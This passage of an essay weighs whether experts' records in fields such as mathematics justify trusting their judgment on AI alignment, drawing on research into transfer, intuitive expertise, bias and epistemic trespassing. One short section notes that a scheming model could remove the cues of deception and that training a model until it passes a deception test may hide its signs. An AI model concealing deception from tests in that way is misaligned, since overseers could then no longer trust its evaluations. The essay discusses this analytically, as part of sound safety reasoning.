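Not everyone accepts the lower figures. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that Sackett and colleagues made the comparison between hiring methods unfair by correcting some for range restriction and not others. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the problem lies in the supervisors' ratings. In data that Hunter published in 1983, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The US Army found a bigger gap, with correlations of 0.63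 for soldiers' core technical proficiency and 0.15 for a measure based on ratings by supervisors and peers.

This gap matters for credibility transfer because a hands-on test resembles a checkable question, and an overall rating resembles the expert opinion that people rely on when nothing can be checked. Cucina and Hayes would say that able people do the work better and that the ratings don't reflect it. If so, ability may help on uncheckable questions more than anyone can observe. Alternatively, a whole job may depend on things that a short task does not, such as persistence and cooperation, and ability may contribute less to these. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point. A soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner shows maximum performance, while a year of ordinary work shows typical performance,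 which also depends on effort. An adviser's most famous proof is closer to maximum performance, and months of reviewing safety plans would be closer to typical performance.

Employers can predict performance better from evidence that is closer to the job. In the 2023 paper, structured interviews (where every applicant answers the same planned questions) had an average validity of 0.42 and job-knowledge tests 0.40, both higher than general ability tests. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* cites a meta-analysis of the American graduate school entrance exam in which subject tests predicted later performance better (0.45) than the general verbal, quantitative and analytical tests (0.34 to 0.38). Cucina and Hayes point out that job-knowledge tests correlate at about 0.50 with ability, so an employer who uses them is partly testing ability. Still, the figures support giving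 more weight to a record in a closer field, as in the earlier comparison of two advisers.

The best evidence for transfer is that ability predicts how well people learn. Cucina and Hayes cite a validity of about 0.55 for ability across ten US Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is a very strong predictor in training and education, although nobody has yet redone those estimates with their method. An outstanding mathematician who moves into alignment is therefore likely to learn the field quickly, at least the parts that offer something reliable to learn from.

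### Practice stays close to home

Far transfer is improvement in one skill caused by training in a very different one. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a mild form of it in 1901 by training people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles. With larger shapes, or shapes that were not rectangles, people improved only about a third to a half as much as they had on the shapes they practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training carries over only as far as two tasks share elements. Their theory predicts frequent transfer between similar skills and little between very different ones.

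Chess is a natural test case because it seems to train concentration, planning and logic. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess players and found that their overall mental ability was half a standard deviation above that of non-players. They then looked at experiments in which researchers gave children chess lessons, music lessons or exercises for working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and tested them on something else, such as mathematics or reading. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations.

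| Training | All experiments | Compared with children who did nothing new | Compared with children who did another new activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.34 standard deviations would move an average child ahead of about 63% of the untrained children, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the comparison children had an activity of their own. Children who start something new are excited and expect to improve, which can raise their scores whatever the activity is. Psychologists call a comparison group that gets its own activity an active control group, and Sala and Gobet treat experiments that have one as better evidence. The experiments could detect a real effect, as working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations whether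 or not the control group was active.

The chess result was the weakest part of this evidence because almost no chess experiment had an active control group. A large trial in England partly addresses this. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* reports that 100 schools with 4,009 pupils took part, and that children in the chess schools had a year of lessons during the school day, usually in place of subjects such as music or sport. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) found no effect on mathematics, reading or science scores a year after the lessons ended. The delay could have hidden a benefit that faded, but a benefit that fades within a year would not justify relying on a mathematician's judgment decades after their training.

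Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people, and added video games and exercise games to the list. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The differences between types of training were no larger than chance would produce. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist.

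Researchers who study music think this goes too far. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses Sala and Gobet's data on music and finds a significant positive effect. It argues that they had excluded some relevant results from the music groups but not from the control groups. *Cognitive enrichment through art* points to a later meta-analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, which covered only children learning an instrument and found an average benefit of 0.26. The children improved in literacy, short-term memory and the control of attention, but not in mathematics or general intelligence. So even the critics' evidence supports modest gains in particular skills, not the improvement in general reasoning that would make a musician a better strategist.

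These experiments lasted months, while a mathematician practises for decades. Nobody can assign people at random to a career in mathematics, but researchers can compare twins instead. In 2016, Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied musical practice over many years in more than 10,000 Swedish twins. People who had practised more had higher IQs on average, but among identical twins, the one who had practised more was no more intelligent than the other. Long schooling may be an exception. Deary and colleagues think education probably has a small effect on intelligence, though schooling is much broader than practice at one skill.

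### How ability can carry over when training does not

Chess lessons do not make people cleverer, even though chess players are cleverer on average than other people. Sala and Gobet attribute the difference to selection, because able people are more likely to take up chess, enjoy it and become good at it. In 1924, after comparing the progress of more than 8,000 high school pupils, Thorndike similarly concluded that those who took Latin or geometry looked like better thinkers mainly because good thinkers were more likely to take those subjects.

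A strong record can be good evidence about a person even if the work behind it taught them nothing general, just as an eye test measures eyesight without improving it. In that case, a mathematician who won major competitions at 17 and one who has spent thirty years proving theorems may give similar evidence of general ability, and the thirty years mostly add knowledge of mathematics. That knowledge helps where alignment research uses mathematics. A probability specialist would have a head start on statistical guarantees for AI systems, for example, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts. It helps much less in judging whether a company will keep its safety promises once a competitor overtakes it.

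This explanation does not apply directly to AI systems. A child already has some ability before a chess lesson, but an AI system's mathematical record comes entirely from training.

### When practice produces good judgment

Practice can still produce excellent judgment within a field. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how much to trust such judgment. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied professionals such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

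The environment has to be regular, meaning that its cues reliably go with what happens next. A burning building shows signs of how the fire is spreading, and a sick newborn shows signs that an experienced nurse can notice before a blood test confirms an infection. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where players cannot know the next card but the odds are stable and skilled players do better over time. Kahneman and Klein contrast such environments with long-term political forecasting and predicting individual share prices, where the cues are so weak that people learn very little from experience.

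People also need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn the cues. But feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to spot patients who would soon develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His excellent record made him more confident in a worthless judgment.

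Confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold, because people can feel as sure of a wrong intuition as of a right one. An adviser's belief that they have good judgment is therefore weak evidence that they do.

James Shanteau had approached the same problem in 1992 by comparing professions. He listed weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, physicists and mathematicians among the good performers, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. The good performers tend to judge things, while the poor ones tend to judge how people will behave. Good performers also repeatedly face similar problems, get feedback, can break a problem into parts, and agree with their colleagues about what to look at. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*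 describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a professional has skill at some parts of the job and little at others, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be very good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the professionals nor their clients can easily tell where the skill stops.

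Mathematicians are on the good list because proofs can be checked and mistakes usually come to light. The same people may be no better than anyone else at judging how an organisation will behave. If someone can be expert in some parts of a profession and not others, a record in mathematics is weak grounds for trusting their judgment in a different profession.

### The same conditions applied to alignment

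Some alignment questions meet both conditions. For example, researchers can test hundreds of times whether a change in training makes a current model flatter users less, and they get results in days. A researcher who has run many such experiments should therefore develop a good sense of what will work. The main threat to that skill is that models change, so cues that were reliable for one generation of systems may be misleading for the next.

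Interpreting a surprising experiment is harder. Suppose a model hides a mistake from its user, and researchers disagree about whether it was deceiving the user or had merely learned to leave out bad news. Further experiments can often narrow this down, but this feedback comes slowly and leaves room for argument. Researchers can probably acquire some real skill at this, and it will be uneven, as physicians' skill is.

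It is much less clear that anyone can learn to predict whether a safety method that works on today's models will also work on far more capable ones. Some patterns may hold from one generation of models to the next. But a researcher sees only a handful of generations in a career, and companies train each one differently, so learning to make these predictions would probably be very slow.

The regularity condition is harder to meet if a model might be scheming, because such a model would have reason to remove the cues. A clean result on a test for deception would then no longer mean what it used to. Developers can also spoil the cues themselves, somewhat as the typhoid physician did. If they train a model until it passes the test, it will pass whether they have removed the deception or only its signs.

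The decision whether to hand safety work over to AI systems this year meets neither condition. It happens only once, its outcome depends on how companies and governments behave, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice. If it goes badly enough, there will be no later decision to apply the lesson to. On Shanteau's criteria it looks more like a parole decision than a weather forecast, and the experts also disagree about which evidence matters.

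Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an adviser on alignment can settle some questions by arguing step by step instead. Careful reasoning can expose a contradiction in a safety plan without any practice at judging such plans, and mathematicians should be good at finding contradictions. But most disagreements about safety plans are about how likely the premises are and how much weight each consideration deserves. People answer those questions with judgment they have trained somewhere, and an adviser on alignment could not have trained it on earlier examples of the same problem.

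### What intelligence does not buy

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak (2013) conclude in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that intelligent people weigh evidence hardly more fairly than others, if at all. They use the term myside bias for the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own prior opinions.

In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78% of the students thought the United States should ban it. When it was an American Ford Explorer, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on university entrance tests showed as much of this bias as the others.

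In a 2007 study, Stanovich and West tested 1,484 students on issues in which they already had a stake. For example, smokers and non-smokers judged a factual claim about the harm of smoking to people nearby. Across eight such comparisons, the study found very little evidence that more able students were less biased. University students differ less in ability than the general population, which could hide some of the correlation between ability and bias. This is unlikely to fully explain the result, because test scores did predict how well students in similar samples did on several other reasoning problems.

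Some research suggested that ability makes the bias worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who were good with numbers were the most politically divided when interpreting data about gun control, apparently because they used their skill to explain away results they disliked. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not reproduce the effect. It is safer to conclude that intelligence gives little protection against bias than that it makes bias worse.

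When a developer chooses an adviser, an excellent record does not make up for a stake in the answer. Someone who has publicly defended a safety plan, or works for the company that proposed it, may be better than a critic at arguing for it but no better at seeing its flaws.

People also need to notice when a question lies outside what they know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", did not exist. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning another group that some terms on their list were invented did not weaken the pattern.

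In a further experiment, an easy quiz about American cities made some people feel knowledgeable about geography. They then claimed more familiarity with nonexistent towns than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz. This is the best evidence that feeling knowledgeable causes the false claims, because the researchers produced the feeling themselves.

The same team later separated real expertise from the feeling of it. In *Does Expertise Protect Against Overclaiming False Knowledge?* (2024), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it, although the protection was modest. So a mathematician should be fairly good at recognising a bogus theorem in their own area. In alignment they may lack that protection,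 but they may also lack the false confidence, because overclaiming in the 2015 experiments depended on how expert people felt in the particular field. The risk is greatest for someone who feels like an expert in alignment before becoming one, whether because of success elsewhere or a few months of reading.

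## The record of experts who left their fields

Accomplished people often make claims about subjects far from their own, and in many cases evidence that could settle the matter arrives later. Comparing the claims with that evidence shows how well credibility transfer has worked in practice.

### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines experts who rely on their competence in one field to pass judgment in another where they lack it. He counts people as experts in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An outsider may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Unlike Goldman, who requires experts to hold more true beliefs than most people do, Ballantyne allows that experts such as Newton can be wrong about a great deal if the evidence of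 their day is misleading.

Ballantyne objects to outsiders holding confident opinions on a question, though not to their investigating it. He thinks such opinions are common because many questions now need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these questions hybridized. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether a safety plan will work on a much stronger AI system is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on how AI systems learn, how companies behave when a competitor is ahead, and what governments are willing to enforce. Hardly anyone is an expert on all of these, so by Ballantyne's standard most people who answer confidently are trespassing, including many alignment researchers.

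### Linus Pauling

Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, one of the greatest chemists of the twentieth century. In the 1930s Pauling used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms form chemical bonds. His theory predicted the lengths and angles of bonds, which other chemists could measure by passing X-rays through crystals. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, and later the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons tests.

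Pauling's first moves outside chemistry went well. In 1949 he and three colleagues showed that people with sickle cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1951 he, Robert Corey and Herman Branson worked out the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes of proteins. But early in 1953 he proposed a three-stranded model of DNA that contained an elementary chemical error. James Watson and Francis Crick soon built a two-stranded model that fitted the X-ray evidence. Pauling saw their model and the X-ray photographs in Cambridge that April and accepted that he had been wrong.

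In *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* (1970), Pauling advised the public to take a gram or more of vitamin C a day to prevent colds, when the official recommendation was less than a tenth of that. He relied heavily on a Swiss trial of schoolchildren at a ski camp. A 2013 review by Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker combined 29 trials with 11,306 people and found that regular vitamin C does not prevent colds in the general population, although it shortens them by about 8% in adults. It halved the number of colds among marathon runners, skiers and soldiers training in severe cold. So the Swiss result was probably real, but Pauling was wrong to apply it to everyone else.

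He then made a much bigger claim about cancer. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported on 100 terminally ill patients who had received 10 grams of vitamin C a day. According to *Why Vitamin C Could Be an Excellent Complementary Remedy to Conventional Therapies*, a review sympathetic to the treatment, the treated patients survived 4.2 times as long as about 1,000 patients who had not received it. A follow-up reported that 22% of the treated patients lived for more than a year, against 0.4% of the others.

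Effects that large would have transformed medicine, but Cameron and Pauling had compared Cameron's patients with people from past hospital records. Nobody had assigned patients at random, so the groups could have differed from the start, for instance in how early a doctor declared each patient beyond help. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* adds that the patients may already have been short of vitamin C, in which case the result might not apply to well-nourished people.

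The Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, then ran two trials in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting vitamin C and who a placebo. *Ascorbate as a Co-Factor for Fe- and 2-Oxoglutarate Dependent Dioxygenases* recounts that one tested patients who had already had chemotherapy, and the other tested 100 patients with colorectal cancer who had not. Neither trial found any difference between the vitamin C and placebo groups.

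Pauling did not change his mind. He had objected that earlier chemotherapy had weakened the patients in the first trial, so the Mayo doctors left such patients out of the second. He then objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon, and he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* describes a bitter public dispute in which Pauling and Charles Moertel, who led the second trial, accused each other's side of misconduct and incompetence.

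Cameron had begun treatment with vitamin C by injection, but the Mayo doctors gave it only by mouth. The difference is important because later research found that injection can produce blood levels up to 100 times higher. That finding led to new trials, with mixed results. *The Effect of Vitamin C (Ascorbic Acid) in the Treatment of Patients* covers ten studies of survival, seven of which found a benefit. Only four of the ten were randomised, and two of those four were favourable. One of these two was small and tested vitamin C together with a leukaemia drug, and the benefit in the other was not statistically significant. Some patients may yet benefit from injected vitamin C. Even if they do, Pauling's confidence in the 1970s went far beyond his evidence, and Ballantyne would attribute his success to luck.

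Pauling's intelligence and general scientific training were the same in both episodes. With DNA, he could look at a photograph and a model and see that he was wrong. Clinical evidence is noisier, because patients differ and recover or decline for many reasons, so he could find a plausible objection to each unfavourable trial. He also had less experience judging such evidence, and by then he had publicly committed to one answer. Alignment strategy leaves even more room for plausible objections than clinical medicine, which at least has trials.

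Frederick Seitz used his reputation to support a cause more directly. He was a leading solid-state physicist and president of the US National Academy of Sciences from 1962 to 1969. He later advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its funding of medical research and became a prominent opponent of the scientific consensus on climate change. In 1998 he signed a letter as a past president of the academy, asking American scientists to join a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The enclosed article looked so much like one from the academy's journal that the academy publicly denied any connection with it. Seitz knew far more physics than most of the scientists who received the letter, but neither his research nor his academy presidency was evidence about the climate.

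### Physicists who changed biology

Some outsiders have transformed the fields they entered. Physicists helped found molecular biology, which explains life through the structure of molecules such as DNA. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger, one of the creators of quantum mechanics, published *What Is Life?*, a book on the physics of heredity. He opened it by acknowledging that scientists are usually expected not to write about subjects they have not mastered. Several physicists later said the book was one reason they turned to biology, but the important discoveries came from people who did laboratory work.

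Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist and worked in Berlin as an assistant to the nuclear physicist Lise Meitner. He became interested in biology in the early 1930s and first worked with a geneticist. In 1937 he moved to California and learned to experiment on viruses that infect bacteria. In 1943 he and the biologist Salvador Luria showed that bacteria become resistant to a virus through random mutations that occur before they meet it. Luria had the idea for the experiment, and Delbrück worked out how widely the number of resistant bacteria should vary from one culture to the next. His mathematics was very useful here because a biologist had found a question that depended on it.

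Crick also began as a physicist and designed naval mines during the Second World War. He moved into biology in 1947, spent two years at a laboratory that studied living cells, and then joined a group in Cambridge that used X-rays to study proteins. He had been learning biology for about six years when he and Watson solved the structure of DNA in 1953. Watson was a biologist who had studied under Luria. Their model depended on X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues.

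Even after that training, Crick made a brilliant argument for a false conclusion. By the mid-1950s biologists knew that DNA has four chemical letters and that proteins consist of 20 kinds of amino acid, but not how the letters specify the amino acids. Groups of three letters give 64 combinations, which seemed too many for 20 amino acids. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel suggested that a cell can read the message without punctuation because groups read from the wrong starting letter have no meaning.

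This rules out AAA and the three others like it, because two in a row would also spell AAA from the second letter. The remaining 60 combinations form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which are rotations of one another. Only one in each set can have a meaning, because ACG written twice contains both of the others. So the code can have at most 20 meaningful combinations, exactly the number of amino acids.

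The agreement was a coincidence, though it looked too good to be one. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made a chain of RNA (the molecule that carries DNA's message) containing only the letter U, and added it to the contents of broken-up bacterial cells. The mixture produced a protein made of a single amino acid, so UUU coded for an amino acid and the theory was wrong. For four years, highly intelligent people had an elegant argument and no test, much like people assessing a safety plan now. Crick and his coauthors had warned that the argument was too precarious to justify much confidence. That caution is a better model for an adviser on uncheckable questions than the argument.

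Delbrück and Crick spent years learning their new field, worked with people who already knew it, and had experiments to correct their mistakes. That fits what Kahneman and Klein would expect, but it is weak evidence that these habits caused their success, because nobody has counted the physicists who did the same things in biology and discovered little.

### How often changing direction works

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021), which *Nature* published in 2025, measures how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the researcher cited in recent work. The score is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the two sets of journals do not overlap.

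For example, suppose 60% of a chemist's past citations went to one chemistry journal and 40% to one physics journal. A new paper that split its citations evenly between the chemistry journal and a medical journal the chemist had never cited would score 0.41. A paper that cited only the medical journal would score 1.

Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* describes a study of more than 25 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. The researchers counted a paper as high-impact if it was in the top 5% for citations in its field and year. Of the papers that moved least from their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. Patents showed a similar pattern, which the researchers call the pivot penalty.

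These figures also show why famous examples mislead. Of 1,000 papers from the smallest moves, 74 would be high-impact, compared with 22 of 1,000 from the largest. Someone who looked only at these 96 successes would find that outsiders wrote nearly a quarter of them, and might conclude that moving to a distant field succeeds fairly often.

Weaker researchers might move more often, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm, so the team also compared papers by the same researcher. Physics World reports that these papers were 2.1% more likely to be high-impact for small moves and 1.8% less likely for large ones. If these are percentage points, as the overall figures suggest, the gap is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 across all researchers. Differences between researchers would then explain only about a quarter of the penalty.

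The penalty appeared in almost every field, at every career stage, and even among highly productive researchers, so a strong record did not remove it. The pandemic provided another test because it led many scientists to change direction at once. COVID-19 papers got more attention than average, but they too had less impact the further their authors had moved from their previous work.

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which is an imperfect guide to its quality. A newcomer unknown in the field may get fewer citations for equally good work. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, obtained one review of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the result but thought the study had not explored the benefits of changing direction enough.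 The reviewer also suggested that rewards might take longer to arrive or that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

Evidence from doctoral admissions suggests that both reputation and knowledge matter. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people applying to change discipline are less likely to be admitted, even though they have no established reputation to lose. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline. Admissions committees may have been underrating good applicants, or the applicants with such a recommendation may have been better prepared. Students who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely than others to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

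Staying with a familiar subject can also be a mistake. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies machine learning researchers as deep learning (the use of large neural networks) took over their field after about 2013. Those who kept to their earlier topics published more, but their work had less influence. When a field changes that quickly, some of an expert's experience may be with methods that no longer matter. Alignment is a young field that depends on machine learning, so an outsider may be less far behind in it than in an old, stable one.

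All these studies cover people who did research in the new field and had it reviewed, or at least applied to study it. A famous scientist who gives a newspaper an opinion has usually done much less. Hill and colleagues also did not measure how well a researcher's earlier success predicts the quality of their work after a move, and credibility transfer depends on that correlation. The penalty shows that people do worse on average after moving, but those who were most successful beforehand might still do better than the others who move.

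### Forecasts and contests

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared how well specialists and outsiders predicted events, using forecasts that could later be checked. Over about two decades from the mid-1980s, he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They estimated the probabilities of outcomes such as a government staying in power, on subjects inside and outside their own specialty. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

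Specialists' political predictions were hardly more accurate than those of experts from other fields who followed the news. Both groups did much better than undergraduates who had read short briefings, but worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

Outsiders matched the specialists on such questions mainly because the specialists were not very good, so the result is not a reason to trust outsiders. If alignment strategy resembles political forecasting, a mathematician who has studied the basics might judge it about as well as a veteran of the field, and a developer should have limited confidence in both. The outsiders in Tetlock's study were also political and economic experts, so they had not moved nearly as far from their fields as a mathematician would.

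Outsiders can even do better than insiders when somebody can check the answers. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted them on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a cash prize, and reviewers judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely the solver was to win.

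The companies' specialists had probably tried the standard methods already, so the remaining problems needed something else. People also chose which problems to attempt, and an outsider would usually enter only after recognising something familiar. One winner was a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents.

Only about 30% of the problems got a winning solution. But a contest needs just one good answer, because the company can test the submissions and ignore the failures. If 100 outsiders try independently and each has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Without a test, the company couldn't tell which answer, if any, was right, and choosing one at random would work 1% of the time. As with published proofs, the successes do not show how good the typical answer is.

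### How modest should outsiders be?

Ballantyne thinks that people who discover they are trespassing should usually either acquire expertise in the other field or give up their confident answer and keep to narrower questions within their own. The philosopher Al Mele acquired such expertise when he learned enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. Ballantyne also considers three defences of trespassing, but he doubts that many trespassers can use them.

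A trespasser might claim that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is fair when the other field is astrology, but the claim is hard to judge without learning something about the field. A trespasser might also claim to have conclusive evidence already, but then it is odd that informed people still disagree.

The defence of trespassing closest to credibility transfer is that an expert's skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne accepts that some do. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and final-year high school students conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history interpreted them best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students, because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. Those historians were still close to their own subjects, though, and Ballantyne thinks skills become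 less useful the further experts go from their fields.

Skills can also carry over when they should not. In another experiment, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three-quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems. A mathematician might make a subtler version of this mistake by turning the question of whether two companies will trust each other into an optimisation problem and solving that correctly instead.

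Ballantyne tests claims of transfer by performance in the new field. If a classical pianist claims to be able to play bebop without having studied jazz, we ask him to play. This test is sensible for jazz, but no performance by a newcomer or an established expert can settle an uncheckable question. Ballantyne also recommends working with experts from the other field, who can say whether an idea sounds right to them. He acknowledges that the outsider then has to know which experts to ask, which is the problem Goldman raises.

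Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that crossing into another field is justified more often than most philosophers recognise, because trespassers more often have the relevant skills and evidence. They add that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and take expert opinion and the state of the debate very seriously.

Fields also overlap, and competence comes in degrees. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant for a patient whose main doctor is a haematologist, a specialist in blood diseases. The haematologist can reasonably reject the advice because the patient is too malnourished to survive the procedure, without claiming to know more about cancer. On this view, someone's authority on a question depends on how much of their competence is relevant to it.

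However, an expert's field can seem closer to a topic than it is. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The public saw a doctor talking about medicine, but his specialty was diseases of the gut. Parents could have asked doctors and researchers in neighbouring fields, many of whom would have pointed out that a single small study proves little. This kind of cross-checking works best when experts in the neighbouring fields know the answer. In early 2020 nobody had settled how COVID-19 spread, so asking more experts produced more disagreement. Alignment strategy is currently closer to that situation than to vaccine safety.

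In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith raises a more basic objection by asking who decides where a field's boundaries are. Experts are usually people whom other experts recognise, and a group can recognise one another for years without knowing much. For example, he says that string theorists promised testable predictions that never came, and that one school of economists built models that bore little resemblance to reality and gave bad advice after the financial crisis. It is easy to tell a chemist from a crank, because the chemist can reliably make things happen with chemicals. Smith thinks that fields without such a test, including philosophy, are more vulnerable to this "epistemic squatting". Conceptual alignment research has no such test either, so its established experts should not assume that a critical outsider must be wrong.

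Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the costs of trespassing and ignores the benefits. Outsiders bring new ideas. In one study of how to make safety gear more comfortable, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters each had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for their own. Competition from outsiders can also make insiders work harder, as when Nate Silver, a baseball statistician, started forecasting elections. And outsiders are freer to question a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Zeynep Tufekci, a writer from outside epidemiology, argued that health authorities were wrong to advise the public against masks, and they later changed their advice.

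Smith is right that an assessment of trespassing has to include its benefits. But most of his successful outsiders worked on questions whose answers could be checked. Richard Feynman, the physicist who helped investigate the Challenger space shuttle disaster, put a piece of the shuttle's rubber seal in iced water and showed that it lost its springiness. Silver's forecasts could be checked against election results. The brewer William Gosset, another of Smith's examples, had spent a year studying with the statistician Karl Pearson before he published the test that made him famous.

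John von Neumann, whom Smith also lists, did both well and badly outside mathematics. He was one of the greatest mathematicians of the century, and his book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern established game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, as a tool for economics. Around 1950 he also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Nobody can test what such an attack would have achieved, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war. He was just as able a mathematician when he gave that advice, and a government that had deferred to him because of it would have killed a vast number of people.

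Ballantyne and Smith therefore disagree less than they seem to. Smith's examples are a good reason to let outsiders propose ideas about anything, including alignment, but a much weaker reason to act on an outsider's confident answer before anyone can test it.

### How onlookers judge outsiders

Credibility transfer also depends on audiences, who often cannot see where an expert's competence ends. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes how audiences trust scientists not to speak as experts outside their own area, and so believe them when they do. One interviewee was troubled by colleagues who move between topics without saying which ones they know about. But the scientists found it hard to define where their own expertise stopped. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a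 specialist.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople are in an even worse position than Goldman believed. For example, a layperson may distrust an expert with a financial interest in the answer but not know enough to tell whether the other side's interests are any less compromising. On this argument, a layperson who picks the winner of a dispute between experts is doing something close to trespassing. A developer without expertise in alignment would do the same by choosing whichever AI adviser seemed more impressive.

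Joseph Marks and colleagues (2019) found that people can misjudge competence even when they have direct evidence of it. Participants learned how several other players answered political questions and how well they sorted geometric shapes into categories. They then sorted shapes themselves for money and could choose whose advice to see. Sorting shapes has nothing to do with politics, so it made sense to consult the players who had sorted best.

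Participants tended to choose players who shared their politics, including some who were worse at the task. They also wrongly believed these players were better at it, and were more influenced by their advice. The result held in two separate groups.

The experiment tested political agreement, and admiration for a difficult proof might not distort people's judgment in the same way. Political agreement can still matter when people choose an adviser on AI, because many already have views about regulation and the companies involved. Marks's participants could at least compare each player's answers with the correct ones, which nobody can do on an uncheckable question.

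## Mathematicians and AI pioneers on alignment

Some mathematicians have left their field to work on alignment, and reporters regularly ask the scientists who founded modern AI whether people will lose control of it. These cases are closer to the question of trusting an AI system's advice than Pauling's claims about vitamins are, because people are judging claims about alignment itself by the strong, checkable records of those who make them.

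### Yudkowsky's case against hiring geniuses

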